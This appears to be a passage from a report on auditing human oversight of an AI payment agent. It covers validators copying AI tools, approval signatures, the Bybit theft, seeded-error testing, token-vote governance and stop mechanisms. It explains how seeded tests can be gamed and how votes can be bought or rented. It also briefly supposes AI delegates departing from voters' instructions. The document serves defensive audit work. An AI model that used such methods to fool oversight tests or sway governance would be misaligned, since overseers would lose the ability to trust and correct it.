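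If a better tool missed only 5 of the 100 wrong payments, five validators who copied it would do slightly better than five independent people. But the firm would be paying five people for one tool's output, which it could get directly for much less, and it could not truthfully call this human review.

Penalties do little to prevent copying, because a stake gives a validator a reason to get the answer right but not to work it out herself. Suppose the stake is $250, twice the amount that makes careful review worthwhile for Maria when half of the wrong approvals come to light. If asking an AI costs her one cent and her own review costs 50, she would earn more by reviewing the invoices herself only if the AI missed more than about 59 per cent of the wrong payments.

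Some paid online workers were already using language models to do their work in 2023. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. From the summaries and the workers' keystrokes, they estimated that 33 to 46 per cent had used a language model. The sample was small and the task was writing, so the figure may not apply to validators. But AI tools have since become much better and easier to use, and a validator who clicks "approve" leaves no text to analyse.

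An auditor can test whether validators judge payments independently by looking for shared mistakes. If two validators each miss 20 of 100 payments known to be wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they should both miss about 4 of the same payments. If they share close to 20 misses, their votes are not independent. They may be using the same AI, but a skilful forgery can also fool two careful people. To find out which explanation is right, the auditor can give both validators invoices that common AI tools get wrong but an attentive accountant would get right.

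## Testing whether an approval was an informed decision

A careful validator with money at stake can still approve a fraudulent payment if her screen shows the wrong account number or she doesn't recognise the warning signs. An auditor therefore has to check whether validators see the payment the firm will actually make, and how often they notice when something is wrong with it.

### What a validator's signature can show

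When Maria presses "approve", her phone or security key signs the payment. A vendor may call this "human approval", but in *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais warns against treating several different events as one. The article is an opinion piece by the founder of the technology company ApexTransform, but the standards it cites make similar distinctions.

| What happened | Usual evidence | What may still be untrue |
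|---|---|---|
| Someone touched the device | A tap on a security key | That it was Maria |
| The device recognised an enrolled user | A PIN, fingerprint or face scan | That it was Maria and not a cousin who knows her PIN |
| A living person was at the camera | A liveness check | That she was approving anything |
| Maria meant to approve this payment | A deliberate action after the details appeared | That she understood the details, or that they were correct |

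Many security keys follow W3C's *Web Authentication* standard (WebAuthn). Its test of "user presence" is typically a touch, and the result is only yes or no. "User verification" requires something more, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. If the same key passes verification twice, the website can infer that the same user was there both times, but W3C cautions that this "user" may be several people who know one PIN or have each enrolled a finger on the same phone. Gervais adds that the result does not by itself show which method the person used, so a validator whom a vendor describes as biometrically verified may have typed a PIN.

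The standard also defines consent, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. Websites often treat a gesture such as a touch as a sign of consent, but the device can detect only the gesture.

NIST's *SP 800-63B-4*, the July 2025 edition of the US guidelines on logging in, treats a login as showing intent if the person has to respond explicitly to each request, for example by pushing a button. This makes it harder for malware to use Maria's key without her knowledge. A face scan is not always enough, because a phone's camera may capture her face while she is doing something else. In that case NIST requires a tap as well.

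If a validator app scans Maria's face once and then signs 30 votes, the scan is evidence of intent for at most one of them. Even a separate tap for each vote shows only that she meant to use her key. To show that she meant to pay €40,000 to a particular account, the firm has to link the tap to the details on her screen.

### Tying the approval to one payment

Banks in the EU already have to make this kind of connection, which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls dynamic linking. When a customer makes a remote electronic payment that requires strong authentication, the bank must make them aware of the amount and the payee. The customer's approval produces a code that is specific to both and becomes invalid if either changes. The bank can accept each code only once, and it must protect the displayed information from tampering at every stage.

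The rule is a good model for approving an AI agent's proposals, although it would not apply to the firm's validators because it covers payment providers and their customers. The firm's own bank may not have to follow it either, because dedicated corporate payment systems are exempt if the authorities consider them equally secure.

An approval can become less informed when it covers many payments. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic linking for batch transactions* addresses batches too long for anyone to read during authentication. The bank must link the authentication code to every payee, but it only has to give the customer the option of checking the list. A manager could therefore approve 400 payments with one tap, without opening the list, and the code would still be valid for all 400 payees. The regulation also ties a batch code to the total amount, not expressly to each payment,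 so moving €5,000 from one payee to another might leave the code valid. A firm can avoid this by hashing the full list, including every account number and amount.

Gervais recommends building the approval screen from the same data that the system will execute. For the invoice agent, this could work as follows:

1. The agent fills in fixed fields for the payee, account number and amount. Software adds a hash of the invoice, an expiry time and a reference number that the firm never reuses.
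2. The validator's screen takes its details from those fields. It adds facts from other sources, such as the account the firm paid last time, and displays the agent's comments separately.
3. The validator's device signs a hash of the fields.
4. Before any money moves, the payment software hashes the instruction it is about to send to the bank. It releases the payment only if three valid signatures match that hash, the approval is still in date and nobody has used it before.

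An auditor can test the last step by obtaining a valid approval and then changing the account number, raising the amount, swapping the invoice or waiting until the approval expires. The software should refuse the payment each time, and should also refuse to pay twice on one approval. Gervais suggests tests like these, and points out that some actions labelled "human-approved" went ahead under a permission that somebody gave earlier. The firm's records should distinguish those actions from fresh decisions.

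These steps stop anyone from changing the account after Maria has signed, but an attacker who controls her screen could still display the supplier's account while her device signs a payment to the fraudster's. The hashes would match because her device and the payment software would both use the fraudster's account number.

One defence is to stop the party that prepares a payment from also displaying it for approval. In Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft W3C standard that Gervais describes, the customer's browser presents the payment details, and the bank checks that the signed data match the transaction it expects. The draft discusses the case of a merchant who gives the bank one amount and the browser another.

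### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, after Bybit's own signers had approved the transaction. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The money was in a cold wallet, which stays offline, and at least three people had to sign any transfer. The signers used a website from another company, Safe, to review and approve transfers.

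The attackers had altered what that website displayed. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports the findings of Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft. Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, seems to have taken control of a Safe developer's computer and planted code that targeted Bybit's signers. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says the code ignored the wallets of Safe's other customers and that nobody noticed the intruders until the theft.

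Bybit's staff thought they were making a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets. Ben Zhou, the chief executive, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that all the signers saw the correct address and transaction data on a page at Safe's real web address. But the transaction they signed changed the software controlling the wallet, which gave the attackers control of the money.

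The signers also had a hardware device that secured their keys. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, includes an account that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on that device. This is compatible with Zhou's version, because the website and the device have separate screens. A second screen protects the signers only if it shows the details in a form they can read and they compare them with those on the first.

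The signatures were valid, but the signers meant to approve a different transfer. Adding more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same page. WebAuthn prevents a signature made for one website from working on another, but that would not have helped either, because the genuine site showed the false details.

The invoice panel would have the same weakness if all five validators used the firm's web page, since anyone who altered the page could obtain all five votes. Because a payment needs three votes, no more than two validators should depend on the same software to display it. An auditor can test this with a page that displays one account but sends another for signing, which at least three of the five validators should notice.

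Fining validators would not have prevented an attack like this, because the page in front of them showed no warning. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*, the legal scholar Johann Laux recalls Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people in this position, the "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame for a faulty system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Before taking Maria's stake, a network should have to show that the screen gave her enough information to reject the payment.

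### How well people judge an AI's proposals

Validators who see accurate details may still judge them badly. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that people keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without precisely defining the term. Green concluded that the vast majority of research on how people use algorithms suggests they cannot oversee them reliably.

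Some of the failures are cases of automation bias, such as following wrong advice despite evidence against it, or failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. In one study that Green cites, London police officers using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

Judges in the United States often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which led to more detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. So a validator who often disagrees with the AI is not necessarily a good overseer. In the studies Green reviews, advice from an algorithm can make people's predictions more accurate, but people are usually wrong about when to depart from it.

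Laux infers from experiments that untrained overseers may be more likely to defer to an AI, while experts may trust themselves too much. Participants followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker among people with forecasting expertise, and when participants chose between the advice and their own judgement. A network could reduce deference by having validators record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, although these experiments did not test that arrangement on invoices.

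There is also evidence of people catching errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation cited by Green found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. They worked in the field they were judging, and county policy gave supervisors full discretion to depart from the score. They probably also had information that the score did not reflect. A validator who sees only the agent's summary and earns a fee per click has none of these advantages. Professional knowledge is not always enough, however, since another study Green cites found that an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

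These findings do not transfer directly to invoices. A validator's task should be easier than a judge's, because a validator can compare an account number with the one on file, while a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. But the studies predate today's language models, and an agent that writes a fluent explanation of why a payment is correct may be more persuasive than a risk score.

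Repetition is likely to make review worse. If the 50,000 monthly votes went to ten or eleven full-time reviewers, each would handle about 230 payments a day, of which two or three would be wrong. Laux notes that overseers can become tired and bored, and Gervais warns that constant prompts turn a decision into a habit. According to Gervais, NIST stopped accepting login prompts that ask people to compare two codes and then approve, because people may approve without comparing them. Attackers had exploited this by wearing people down with requests.

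Gervais would therefore ask for fresh confirmation only when an action is hard to reverse, sends data or money outside the organisation, or gives the agent more powers. All of the firm's payments go outside the organisation, so it would need a narrower rule, such as the earlier idea of reviewing only payments with new bank details. Under a similar exception in EU payment law, a bank must authenticate a customer who adds someone to a list of trusted payees but may skip the check for later payments to that payee.

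### Designing oversight on the assumption that people will fail

Laux argues that institutions should expect human overseers to make mistakes or have bad incentives, and should design oversight accordingly. He calls this approach institutionalised distrust and borrows it from democratic theory, in which courts and elections exist partly because officials may abuse their power. He sets out six principles, including that institutions should justify their choice of overseers, make decisions collectively and publish how well the overseers perform. He intends the principles mainly for public bodies, but a firm could adopt most of them.

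The principle of collective decisions is the one that applies most closely to a validator panel. Laux says two people are almost always too few to improve a judgement by pooling their views, and suggests adding a third. Larger groups can do better if their members have different knowledge and their biases cancel out, but members can also amplify each other's errors. Two accountants who can each veto a payment may still catch more fraud than one, because a veto does not depend on combining their views.

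The principle of justification requires evidence that oversight works. Green proposes that before a public agency uses an algorithm, it should publish this evidence and its reasons for using the algorithm, then obtain approval after public review. Laux supports much of this but cautions that it works better when people agree on what a good result is. It is easier to test whether overseers prevent injuries than whether they make decisions fair. Invoices suit such testing because the correct response to a duplicate or a changed account is usually known.

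In *The Human Interface*, Laux gives the example of a firm that hands its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to say that it has instructed her. To know whether the instructions worked, the firm would have to test her afterwards, which Laux concedes is slower and more expensive than a checklist.

### What happens when validators see only part of a request

The information a validator receives can make a test meaningless. To speed up review, a network might split the check of each invoice into three questions. One validator checks that the amount matches the invoice, another that the supplier is on the approved list, and a third that somebody ordered the goods. All three could correctly answer "yes" for an invoice that the firm already paid last week. Nobody would catch the duplicate, because none of the questions involves comparing the invoice with earlier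 ones.

Small questions are easier to answer, and the auditor can check the answers more precisely. But the results depend heavily on how the software divides the work. In the TRUST study, the combined human and machine reviewers scored 0.89 at finding errors in maths solutions, but only 0.40 when the researchers split the reasoning in simpler ways.

At least one validator should see the whole request, along with the supplier's recent payments. The auditor's test cases should also include errors that validators can find only by comparing several documents. If validators catch every wrong amount but no duplicates, the cause may be how the firm divides the work rather than carelessness.

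### Measuring misses with seeded errors

The most direct test is to seed the normal queue with errors and count how many the panels approve. Suppose the assessor adds 300 errors and the panels reject them all. If the panels missed 1 per cent of errors, they would reject all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The assessor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent. At that rate, on average no more than about one of the firm's 100 wrong payments a month would get through.

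When the panels miss no seeds, dividing 3 by the number of seeds gives the approximate upper limit on their miss rate, which is about 3 per cent for 100 seeds. With 300 seeds, the limit is about 1 per cent for no misses, 1.6 per cent for one and 2.6 per cent for three. Panels of independent validators who each miss one wrong payment in five would approve about 17 of the 300 seeds.

It takes much longer to measure one person's performance. If seeds made up 5 per cent of the queue, the firm would add about 526 a month to its 10,000 real payments. If five of the 200 validators voted on each seed, Maria would see about 13 a month. Even if she caught all 13, her true miss rate could be as high as 21 per cent, and it would take nearly two years to show her 300 seeds. But a validator who approves everything would miss all 13, so the network could identify the worst validators within a month.

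Seeds can also deter careless voting. If 5 per cent of cases are seeds and the network penalises every miss, a stake of about $10 is enough to make a 50-cent review worthwhile, because 5 per cent of $10 is 50 cents. The network could then penalise careless voters without waiting for suppliers to complain. At two minutes a vote, the seeds would add about 88 hours of review a month.

The assessor also has to count how many genuine payments the panels reject, because a panel that rejected every payment would catch all 300 seeds but leave the firm's suppliers unpaid.

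Where the seed enters the system affects what the test measures. If the assessor sends a false invoice to the agent, validators see it with whatever reassuring comment the agent writes, as they would in a real fraud. The agent may catch some false invoices, so the assessor should count only those that reach the validators. Adding a finished proposal directly to the queue gives the assessor more control but may leave out the comment that would have misled the validators.

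The firm must not lose money on a seed that the panel approves, so someone has to keep a list of the seeds and block them before they reach the bank. The payment software should receive the list only after the panel has voted. Otherwise, someone who can see the software's data could warn the validators.

### How a seeded test goes wrong

The calculation assumes that validators treat seeds like any other payment. If all the seeds arrive on a Monday or come from unfamiliar suppliers, validators can learn to recognise them, reject them and approve everything else. They would then get a perfect score while approving all 100 real errors.

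To check for this, the assessor can mix 50 seeds with 50 real past wrong payments and ask experienced validators, outside the live queue, which are which. Someone who guesses will get about 50 right and has less than a 3 per cent chance of getting 60 or more. A score well above 50 means the seeds are too easy to recognise. Changing the people who write the seeds would help, since each writer is likely to have habits. Laux recommends rotating auditors for a different reason, to keep them from becoming too close to the companies they audit, and notes that frequent changes can reduce expertise.

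A leaked list has the same effect as recognisable seeds, however well the seeds are written. The firm has a motive to leak the list if a good score helps sell its product, and so does the network if a good score helps it keep customers. An outside assessor should therefore write the seeds and keep the list. The assessor can publish a salted hash of the list before the test and reveal the list afterwards to prove that nobody removed missed seeds from it, although someone could still have seen the list early.

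Seeds can also differ from the errors that matter. Suppose 25 of the firm's 100 wrong payments involve a changed bank account, but the assessor seeds only duplicates and inflated amounts. The panels could reject all 300 seeds and still miss all 25 changed accounts. The assessor should test each kind of error separately, which requires more seeds. If the assessor splits the 300 seeds equally among three kinds and the panels catch them all, the limit is about 3 per cent for each kind.

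Seeded cases can only include kinds of fraud that somebody has already thought of, and seeds based on past cases favour errors that somebody eventually discovered. It would help to hire people to invent new frauds without telling them what the validators have learned to look for.

Comparing the results with real errors can reveal all of these problems. If the panels miss 2 per cent of the seeds, about 2 of the 100 real wrong payments should get through each month. If suppliers and banks report 20 wrong payments, either the seeds are easier to catch than the real errors or validators know which payments are seeds. A low number of reports is less reassuring, because some frauds take months to discover.

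Adding 5 per cent seeds raises the share of wrong payments in the queue from 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent, which may make validators more alert. If the firm adds seeds only during the annual audit, the result may therefore be better than its performance in the other eleven months. Even a continuous test measures Maria together with any tool she uses, so a high score alone does not prove that a human did the reviewing.

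### Review times, rejections and reasons

Logs can help an assessor decide where to look more closely. At two minutes each, Maria's 250 votes should take more than eight hours a month. If she cast them all in 20 minutes, she spent less than five seconds on each and cannot have compared the invoice with earlier payments. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she did compare them, because she may have left the file open while she made coffee. The assessor can learn more by checking whether she spends longer on difficult cases. A ten-page invoice with new bank details should usually take her longer than a repeat order, whereas a script with random delays might show no such difference.

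A low rejection rate can also be a warning sign, but only over enough votes. Suppose careful validators catch four wrong payments in five and never reject a genuine one. Each would reject 0.8 per cent of the payments they see, or about two a month, but would still have a 13 per cent chance of rejecting none in a given month. An assessor who accused every validator with no rejections of carelessness would therefore accuse many careful people. Over three months, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. The network's total is more reliable, even in the first month. Its validators should together make about 400 rejections a month, and a total of 20 would be hard to explain unless the agent had become much more accurate.

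Validators who know the firm watches this figure can reject a few payments at random. The assessor should therefore check how many rejections were correct and whether validators rejected the seeds more often than genuine payments.

Written reasons given at the time of the vote contain more information. In a reply to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, the forum post about recording an overseer's decision, Mototsugu Shiraki suggests recording four things: the question the person had to decide, what they were trying to protect, the limits of their authority and why they reached their decision. Recording the aim beforehand makes it harder to invent a justification once the outcome is known. Shiraki does not report trying this, and it would be slow for 50,000 votes. The firm could instead ask validators to explain every rejection and a random sample of approvals.

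"The account matches the last six payments" would be a useful reason, unlike "Looks fine", because the assessor can check it against the files. But an AI tool with access to the files could write the same sentence, so a correct reason is stronger evidence that the invoice was checked than that Maria checked it.

Another contributor to the thread, Remy Wehrung, expects firms to rely on AI monitors to record whether reviewers had the right information and a chance to intervene. Monitors could do this for far more payments than human assessors could. But Shiraki replies that monitors can confirm only that a review step took place, and cannot supply a person's reasons if nobody recorded them at the time.

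## Checking who can change or stop the AI: token votes and operational control

A validator who spots a fraudulent payment can vote against it but cannot change the AI agent's rules or switch it off. In most firms, those powers belong to the people who run the system. Several blockchain projects propose to share them with token holders.

Humans.ai argues for token votes in a blog post, *Presenting the AI DAO*. Its example is an algorithm that a medical school develops and then hands to the wider healthcare community, whose members decide how others may use it. They can all read the rules and the tallies, and software carries out the result, so nobody has to trust a manager to do it. Doctors outside the school get a formal say that they don't have over most commercial AI. Token votes can also handle urgent decisions. Imperial College London's *Are decentralised platforms really about to deliver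 a world without bosses?* reports that members of MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency lending project, settled such decisions by proposing and voting, though it concludes that DAOs overall fall short of their decentralised ideal.

The Humans.ai post also claims that all members have equal roles in voting, but then explains that voting power is proportional to stake. One hospital with 10,000 tokens could therefore outvote 99 doctors with 100 each.

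### How a vote changes an AI's settings

In Humans.ai's plan, token holders' votes bind the owner of an AI model only if the owner has opened the model's settings to a DAO. Advisory and binding votes could produce the same tally, so a tally alone doesn't show whether the token holders or the owner made the decision.

Suppose Alice switches her voice model to a DAO. One token holder wants the voice to read political advertisements as well as business videos. *White Paper 1.0* covers some of the steps, and Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-AI*, describe the usual order of a DAO vote. Together they suggest the following process:

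1. The holder submits a proposal, and other holders discuss it in an online forum.
2. Holders vote within a fixed period. The blockchain has a default length for this, which each model's community can change.
3. Software weighs the votes by stake and checks whether enough tokens took part and enough of them backed the change. Humans.ai also mentions confirming voters' identities, but doesn't explain how this would affect the count.
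4. Some DAOs then allow time for members to appeal or leave.
5. Software changes the setting, and human validators start to apply the new rule.
6. When validators approve a political advertisement, an oracle tells the computer that runs the model to start.

The weak point is the last step, between the blockchain and the model. The software on the blockchain can only send a message, and whoever controls the computer running the model decides whether the model has to wait for that message.

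Holders could vote on which requests the model accepts, the price, the stakes and the division of the profits. The company's examples do not include retraining the model or switching it off, although holders could come close to switching it off by refusing every type of request. They would have a financial reason not to, because they also have a say over the money the model earns from accepted requests, while Alice would bear most of the harm from misuse. An assessor should find out whether Alice can still change the approval rules after she hands over the settings.

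### Botto, an AI artist with voting token holders

Humans.ai's scheme is a plan, but token holders already direct an AI system called Botto, which makes and sells pictures. Each week, according to Fortune (2023), the software generated between 4,000 and 8,000 images, and a "taste model" chose 350 to show to the community. The image that won the vote went to auction, and the votes helped to train the taste model and the software that writes the prompts. People with more tokens had more say. By 2025, visitors to the website could vote on images without investing any money, according to Fortune (2025).

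According to Botto's documentation, token holders also vote on updates to the art engine. The project describes these votes as binding, but they take place on Snapshot, a website that counts votes outside the blockchain, so someone with access to the engine probably has to carry out the approved updates. Mario Klingemann, the artist who started the project, also serves as its "artistic and ethical guardian", according to Meier's *Inside the BottoDAO*.

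Botto's voters have more influence over how an AI develops than most users do. But they saw at most 9 per cent of the week's images, and the AI chose which ones. Picking a favourite picture is also much easier than noticing that a system has gone wrong and stopping it.

### Turnout and concentration in large DAOs

Few token holders vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average participation rate of about 6.3 per cent in DAOs, compared with 70 to 80 per cent in traditional corporations. DL News reported that the numbers of proposals and voters both fell sharply in several major DAOs in 2025.

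The most recent detailed figures on voting power come from *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which examined 48 large, active DAOs on Ethereum using data from September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. In 36 of the DAOs, holders must register their tokens before they can vote, and on average they had registered only 21 per cent of the tokens in circulation. At that rate, if holders vote with all the registered tokens, those with a little over 10 per cent of the tokens in circulation can decide the result. Botto's holders had registered about 41 per cent.

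An address doesn't always represent one person. A cryptocurrency exchange may hold thousands of customers' tokens at one address, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is. But the exchange may also be able to vote with those tokens. Pahari and colleagues found that Binance, the largest exchange, held enough tokens to guarantee the outcome of votes at Lido, one of the 48 DAOs. Ownership can also look too dispersed because one person can use many addresses, and only two of the 48 DAOs check voters' identities.

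This makes it hard to hold voters accountable. In *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper, Born, Gati and colleagues tried to identify the top voters in four large DAOs by searching the web for their names and addresses, but could not identify about a third of them. Their data are from 2022 and 2023, and all these studies concern mostly financial projects. The figures for an AI model's token could differ, so a vendor should supply its own.

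### Buying a majority

In July 2026, an attacker took about $20 million from BonkDAO by winning a vote, according to The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). BonkDAO manages the treasury of the cryptocurrency BONK. The attacker submitted a proposal on 30 June, claiming it would reward people who voted yes. The security firm Halborn explains that the proposal also contained a hidden clause that would send 4.43 trillion BONK to the attacker's address.

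The proposal needed yes votes from only about 1 per cent of the token supply. Halborn puts the cost of buying those tokens at about $4.4 million. COIN360 reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis put the cost at $8 million, including borrowed tokens. Even at the higher figure, the attacker took about two and a half times what the votes cost, and could sell the purchased tokens afterwards.

The software did exactly what the vote authorised, which led one industry adviser to ask whether this was "just a functioning DAO". Supporters claim automatic execution is one of the main advantages of token votes, and here it carried out the theft. If votes controlled the invoice agent's rules, a fraudster could buy enough tokens to remove the check on new bank accounts and then submit false invoices.

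Renting votes can be much cheaper than buying tokens. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that in April 2025 someone paid about $10,000 for votes attached to $6.5 million of tokens in Arbitrum, another large DAO. The votes were for a seat on the committee responsible for oversight and transparency.

A buyer of votes has to trust the sellers to vote as agreed. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) shows how software it calls a Dark DAO could remove the need for this trust. The seller uses a wallet whose secret keys only the wallet's software can use. The seller transfers the right to vote on a proposal to the buyer's software, and the wallet signs whatever vote that software chooses. The seller cannot change that vote afterwards. If the software also keeps the deal confidential, the public record contains only ordinary votes with valid signatures. This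 research design doesn't show that anyone has bought an election this way, but a normal-looking tally doesn't rule it out.

### Defences and what they assume about identity

Each of the common defences relies on a different assumption about who the voters are.

| Defence | How it helps | What it assumes about identity |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before execution | Gives people time to notice and cancel a harmful decision | Nothing about the voters, but those who can cancel must be independent of the attacker |
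| Locking tokens before a vote | Exposes voters to a fall in the token's price | The person who votes is the one who would lose money |
| Delegation | Lets active, informed people vote for inactive holders | Delegates are separate people with no hidden paymaster |
| One person, one vote | Extra tokens bring no extra votes | Each account belongs to one person, who controls it |
| Quadratic voting | Each extra vote costs more than the last | Nobody can split their tokens between accounts |

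Delays are useful because they don't require anyone to identify the voters. BonkDAO had no delay between approval and execution, according to Blockaid, a security vendor that also recommends higher thresholds and limits on what a single vote can do. A longer voting period can also help. At the lending project Moonwell, someone used about $1,800 of tokens to threaten $1 million through a governance proposal. The proposal quickly attracted enough votes to be valid, but opponents had gained a majority by the time The Block published *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack*.

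Pahari and colleagues found that none of the DAOs in their sample that require locked tokens had suffered a vote-buying attack. But long locks encourage holders to use intermediaries, which lock the tokens for them and receive the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controlled 53 per cent of the voting power in the DAO Curve.

Delegation also tends to concentrate power. In a fifth of the DAOs studied, the ten largest delegates had over 5 percentage points more of the voting power than the ten largest direct voters. Delegates may be cheaper to bribe, too. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, points out that they vote with other people's tokens and so lose little if an attack destroys the tokens' value.

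Quadratic voting charges the square of the number of votes, so 100 votes on a proposal cost 10,000 tokens. Someone who splits those tokens equally between 100 accounts can buy 10 votes with each, or 1,000 in total. With 10,000 accounts, they get 10,000 votes, the same as under one token, one vote. Quadratic voting therefore needs proof of personhood as much as one-person-one-vote does, and Idena's experience with puppeteering applies to both. A verified person could also put their key in a Dark DAO wallet.

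Checking documents is stricter but can discourage people from taking part. Goldfinch, one of the two DAOs that verify identities, had registered only 0.43 per cent of its tokens.

### AI agents as voters

Even a vote with high turnout and no bribery may not reflect human judgement, because software can vote too. Capponi and colleagues gave an AI agent 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs and asked it to choose the option best for the organisation's long-term growth. Its choices matched the actual outcomes 92.5 per cent of the time. Among humans who had voted at least five times, the average voter was on the winning side 76.6 per cent of the time.

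Most of the votes were one-sided, so their outcomes were easy to match. In half of them, the winning option received at least 99 per cent of the voting power. The agent matched 99 per cent of the outcomes on two-option proposals to change something, but a script that always voted for the change would probably have done almost as well. The agent matched only 54 per cent of the outcomes on the 156 closest votes.

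The agent could also see forum discussions and how the voting was going, so it might have copied the majority. Without that information, it still matched 91.7 per cent of the outcomes. This suggests that it could predict most results from the proposal and the DAO's history, though the model's training data may have included some of the results.

The study shows that a tally would look much the same if AI agents had cast some of the original votes, though it doesn't show that any did. An assessor who sees 98 per cent support for a new AI rule therefore can't infer that people considered it. A close result wouldn't show that they had either, since an agent's vote and a person's vote leave the same kind of signature. The assessor has to ask the largest voters and delegates who or what decides their votes, and then ask a few of them to explain a recent one.

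AI delegates could still be useful. In *Agents are starting to operate real systems*, Catalini, Crowley and colleagues suggest that such delegates could interpret dense proposals and vote according to each person's stated preferences. They add that the delegates would have to be accountable to the people they represent and unable to depart from those people's instructions. Otherwise the company behind a popular model could influence thousands of votes at once, including votes on how to restrict its own products.

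### Who runs the model

Catalini and colleagues also argue that, even if every voter is human, informed and honest, people's authority over an AI is "pretty thin" if a single provider can update the model, adjust its constraints or override its decisions. Their article appeared in a newsletter from a16z crypto, the blockchain investment arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm has no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in the kind of project it invests in, although the article recommends more blockchain technology as the remedy.

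DAOs have already run into this problem with ordinary software. According to DL News, it emerged in December 2025 that fees from a service on the lending platform Aave were going directly to the company Aave Labs without the DAO's approval. Carrying out the result of a vote can also depend on the losers' cooperation. Pahari and colleagues describe two DAOs, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, that elect their councils outside the blockchain. After an election, the old council members have to hand over control of the shared wallet themselves.

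Suppose token holders vote that the invoice agent must not pay a new bank account until someone has phoned the supplier. Whether the vote has any effect depends on how the firm connects it to the agent's payments.

| Arrangement | What happens if the firm ignores the vote |
|---|---|
| The blockchain records the result, and an employee is supposed to change the agent's settings | The agent carries on as before |
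| The firm's payment software reads the result and blocks payments that break the rule | The payments stop until the firm edits its software |
| A bank or a smart contract, which is a program on the blockchain, holds the money and requires a signature that the firm cannot produce | The payments stop, unless the firm has other money or can replace the contract |

In the first arrangement, the vote is only recorded. In the second, it restricts the agent but not the firm. In the third, the action requires the vote, so the agent can't pay without it.

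Catalini and colleagues want the third kind, with the results executed automatically. They also want proof of what went into the model's training, which instructions it follows and what it did, and assurance that the provider can't change it after deployment. Some of this is technically possible. Allen and colleagues describe "trusted computers", which can issue a certificate that a particular program produced a particular output. Such a certificate could show that the agent behind a payment was the version that token holders approved. It wouldn't prevent the firm from running a different version elsewhere, unless the bank refused payments without a certificate.

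A smart contract can withhold only what it controls, such as tokens or signatures. It can't switch off a model that runs on the firm's own computers and needs nothing from the contract. Contracts also often have administrators who can change them. In April 2026, an attacker took over the administrative powers of the Security Council at Drift, a trading project, and stole about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

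The people who run a blockchain can also override a contract, even one without an administrator. In 2016, an attacker exploited a bug to drain about $60 million from The DAO, an early investment fund, and the Ethereum community changed the blockchain to reverse the loss (Fortune, 2026).

### Buterin's proposal for hardware that needs regular permission

Buterin's January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later* proposed building controls into computer hardware so that the world's available computing power could be cut by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became dangerous. He preferred to make people legally liable for the harm they cause with AI, and suggested the hardware controls in case liability proved too weak.

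Under Buterin's proposal, each industrial-scale AI machine would contain a secure chip that needed signatures once a week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any body withheld its signature, the machines would stop when the current permission ran out. The signatures would work for every machine or none, so nobody could authorise one company's machines while shutting down its rivals'. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain.

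This is the strong form of gating, because the operator needs fresh permission to continue. The machine stops if that permission doesn't arrive, whereas an ordinary stop button fails if the stop order doesn't arrive. The chip provides the power to stop the machines, and the blockchain has the minor role of making the permission public and the same for everyone.

The scheme has several weaknesses. It depends on chips that owners can't tamper with, and it doesn't cover machines made without them. Three bodies that all rely on the same adviser would give little more protection than one. Withholding an all-or-nothing signature to stop one faulty system would stop the rest too, so the bodies might hesitate to do it. The signatures control only whether the machines run, not what the AI does while they are running.

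A firm could use the same idea on a small scale by having its bank accept the agent's payments only while two outside accountants keep renewing a permission. At 10,000 payments a month, an agent with a weekly permission could make about 2,300 more payments after the accountants decided to stop it, compared with about 330 with a daily permission. But the shorter the permission, the more often an absent accountant would hold up genuine payments.

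### Testing who is in control

An assessor who wants to know whether token holders or outside overseers control an AI should ask for:

- the names of everyone who can change the model, its instructions, its limits or the payment software, including outside suppliers;
- a log of all such changes in the past year, matched to the votes that authorised them (if there were 40 changes and three votes, the token holders decided very little);
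- a demonstration that one past vote changed the running system, preferably a vote that the operator opposed;
- the voting power of the ten largest holders and delegates, with linked addresses grouped together, and the cost of buying or borrowing a majority;
- the names of the people who can cancel a vote, pause the system or replace the contract;
- a test in which one required signature is missing, to see whether the action fails;
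- a witnessed stop test, with its response time.

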